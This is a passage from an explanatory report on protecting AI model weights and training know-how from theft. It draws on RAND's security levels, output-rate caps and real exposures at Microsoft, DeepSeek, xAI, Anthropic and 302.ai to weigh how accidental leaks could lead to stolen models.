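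| Less secure ways in | A token that replaced signing in | A query page with no password |

RAND uses Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak as an example of incorrect configuration. Another of its examples is closer to DeepSeek's mistake. In 2017, attackers broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases that their owners had left open without a password, and demanded ransoms.

Exposed credentials are also common. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers save to GitHub contain an unprotected secret. As an example of less secure access routes, it cites hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, that left their server control panels online without a password.

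The main risk to weights comes from less secure copies. Researchers copy a model to another server for an experiment and forget the copy, or a training run leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model. The security team may not know these files exist. A thief who finds one does not have to get past the defenses around the main copy.

### From a leaked key to a stolen model

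An outsider can use a leaked key to steal a model only if they find the key while it still works. The key must also give access to secret weights, either directly or through another system. The intruder then has to be able to read the whole weights file and copy it out before anyone stops them.

Wiz showed that an outsider could find passwords in Microsoft's backups and keys in DeepSeek's logs, but not whether they still worked. No public evidence connects any of them to a server with unreleased weights on it.

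The conjecture is plausible, though. RAND describes an attack on the Sands casino company in which hackers broke into a poorly protected test server, found a senior engineer's credentials there and used them to get into the rest of the network. DeepSeek's database may have been on a test server too. The Sands case shows that this kind of attack can work, but how likely it was to work at DeepSeek or Microsoft depends on what the exposed secrets gave access to, which neither company has explained.

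### Measures that would break the chain

RAND sorts its recommended defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measure | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege | A leaked secret opens only what its owner needed |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, with checks on copies | A laptop backup contains no weights, and the company can find stray copies |
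| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage in a few places | Researchers can't make extra copies for themselves |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output | Copying the file takes years |

SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet achieve it.

Both exposures broke the rule of least privilege, which is part of SL1, the lowest security level. They show that even Microsoft can fail at the basics somewhere, but they don't show that either company's weights are at SL1 or below, because a company can guard its models much better than its logs. RAND says the main concern at SL2 is leaving no "blind spots," and a forgotten token in a three-year-old GitHub project is a good example of one.

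SL2 would also require anyone accessing the weights to confirm their identity with a physical security key, so a password leaked from an old backup wouldn't be enough. Researchers may still copy weights to other servers, but the company must either block copies that break its rules or regularly search for them.

At SL3, even authorized employees must work through software that lets them run or adjust the model without reading all its weights, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy. These limits would help against insiders as well as strangers, which matters because people who had permission to use LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked them.

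### How long copying takes

Suppose an intruder has got as far as a model with 670 billion parameters, about the size of DeepSeek's R1. At one byte per parameter, the file is 670 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, the copying time is:

670 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 5,360 seconds, or about 1.5 hours

Now suppose the company has capped the connection at 100 kilobytes per second:

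670,000,000 kilobytes ÷ 100 kilobytes per second = 6,700,000 seconds, or about 78 days

The cap gives the security team 11 weeks to notice the theft instead of an afternoon.

However, the thief may not need the whole file. Models often work reasonably well with only 4 bits per parameter, and a thief who copied only those bits would finish in 39 days. Many large models use only some of their parts on any given piece of text, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the file were at most a tenth of its real size. Copying a file of that size under the cap of 100 kilobytes per second would take only eight days.

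RAND's own suggested limits are far tighter:

| Limit on output | Time to copy 670 GB | Time to copy a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 78 days | 8 days |
| 5% of the file's size per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for SL3) | 191 years | 19 years |

The SL3 limit is lower than the SL4 limit because it covers only a special connection for researchers who want to run their own code on the weights. The SL4 limit covers every connection between the protected machines and the outside world. The company has to build it into the hardware, for example by using cables that can't carry data any faster, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't remove it.

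The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be harmful and ineffective. The limits might indeed hurt legitimate work. For this model, 5% a year works out to about 1 kilobyte, or roughly 250 tokens of text, per second. That might be enough for a single server, but a data center that answers thousands of people at once needs to send out much more.

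A cap also protects only the copies stored behind it. If a researcher keeps a second copy in an ordinary cloud storage account and somebody publishes a link like Microsoft's, a stranger can download the model at full speed. The cap therefore works only if the company also controls where other copies are stored.

### What later exposures reached

AI companies have continued to expose data by accident, but the later cases have not brought any known leak of secret weights either.

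In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) in a publicly accessible Azure storage container belonging to 302.ai, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). 302.ai gives customers access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. It passes customers' questions on to the models' developers, so it would have no need for the developers' secret weights. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, but images, video and audio took up nearly all the space. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had taken anything.

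Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had two accidents within a week in March 2026. First, it left nearly 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog open to the public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). The blog's publishing software made uploaded files public by default. Many of the files were old images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, which the draft described as far ahead of other models at cyberattack and defense. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed off the files after Fortune alerted it. Outsiders learned that the model existed, but they couldn't use or download it.

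Days later, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The company had meant to release only the finished program on NPM, a site where developers share software, but it apparently uploaded the original code as well. The code ran to about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files, according to Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026). Anthropic said the release contained no sensitive customer data or credentials, and the weights weren't in it. But competitors could learn from the code how Anthropic builds the software around the model, which tells the model how to use other programs and limits what it may do. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

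The exposure that came closest to secret models was at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee had published a private key on GitHub that for two months could have let anyone send questions to private xAI models. Some seemed to be custom-made to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The key gave access to about 60 models, apparently including unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, according to BeyondMachines' summary of an analysis by the security firm GitGuardian. In July 2025, a US government employee, Marko Elez, published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

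A leaked key lets someone question a model but doesn't give them its weights, and the access ends if the company cancels the key. However, someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model to imitate it. This is called distillation, and it is also on RAND's list of 38 routes. It may even be possible to work out weights from a model's answers. Researchers have recovered a small part of some OpenAI models this way, but RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible." There is no evidence that anyone used the xAI keys for either purpose.

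### Can a company wall off its weights?

A lab could reasonably object that these leaks are almost no evidence of how well it protects its weights. Different people run the blog, often with software bought from another company, and they don't need access to the weights to publish a press release. It makes sense to spend less on guarding logos than on guarding a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND partly agrees. It considers weights easier to protect than training data or a model's architecture, because most people who use a model never need to read the weights file.

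The record since 2023 fits this view. Accidents have exposed chats, drafts, source code and keys, but none is known to have exposed a leading model's secret weights. The record leaves out any thefts that have gone undetected or undisclosed.

The objection also assumes that labs already restrict access to their weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, gave people full access to the weights. Making those people use a restricted interface slows their research, so a lab in a hurry has a reason to delay the change. Some of RAND's experts thought a company had to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

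Anthropic's blog files are very weak evidence about how it stores Claude. Microsoft's storage account is better evidence of the risk to model weights, because it held models, and the same link would have exposed any secret ones among them.

Even a well-protected model depends on someone acting on security warnings, and at Microsoft and xAI, correct warnings did not lead to a prompt fix. Microsoft's scanner found the bad link, but the company dismissed the alert. GitGuardian warned the xAI employee about the exposed key on March 2, 2025, but the key still worked until April 30, according to BeyondMachines.

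### Know-how is harder to contain

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better, are also valuable and would remain exposed if a lab protected only its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines how to protect them. The report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who obtained the latest methods could save years of work.

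A company can put its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods to do their jobs. Their insights end up in code on their hard drives, in documents and messages, and in their heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal these insights. Some require no hacking, because an employee may give away an idea in a casual conversation or conference talk.

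Limits on the rate of output do little to protect training techniques. A 10-kilobyte note, a few pages of plain text, could explain an important one. Under the strictest limit in RAND's examples, 400 kilobytes per hour, sending that note out would take 90 seconds.

An accident can therefore be serious even if it exposes no weights. The Teams messages in Microsoft's backups were far too small to contain a large model, but messages like those could easily describe how to build one. The Claude Code release exposed a good deal of engineering, though none of Claude's weights. Tech Times UK reported that the 302.ai files included documents about developing language models. So an insight can also leak through a service the lab doesn't control, if an employee uploads a document there to get help with it.

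Stolen know-how is less immediately useful than stolen weights, though. Someone with the weights can run the finished model at once, whereas someone with the know-how still needs chips, data and people who can train a model. A state or a rival lab may already have all of these, but most criminals don't.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defense, which means dividing information so that few people or computers hold a complete insight. The first steps are ordinary good practice, such as giving people access only to the projects they work on. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and restrictions on remote work and travel. For researchers used to sharing ideas freely, these measures would be a much bigger change than losing direct access to a file of weights.
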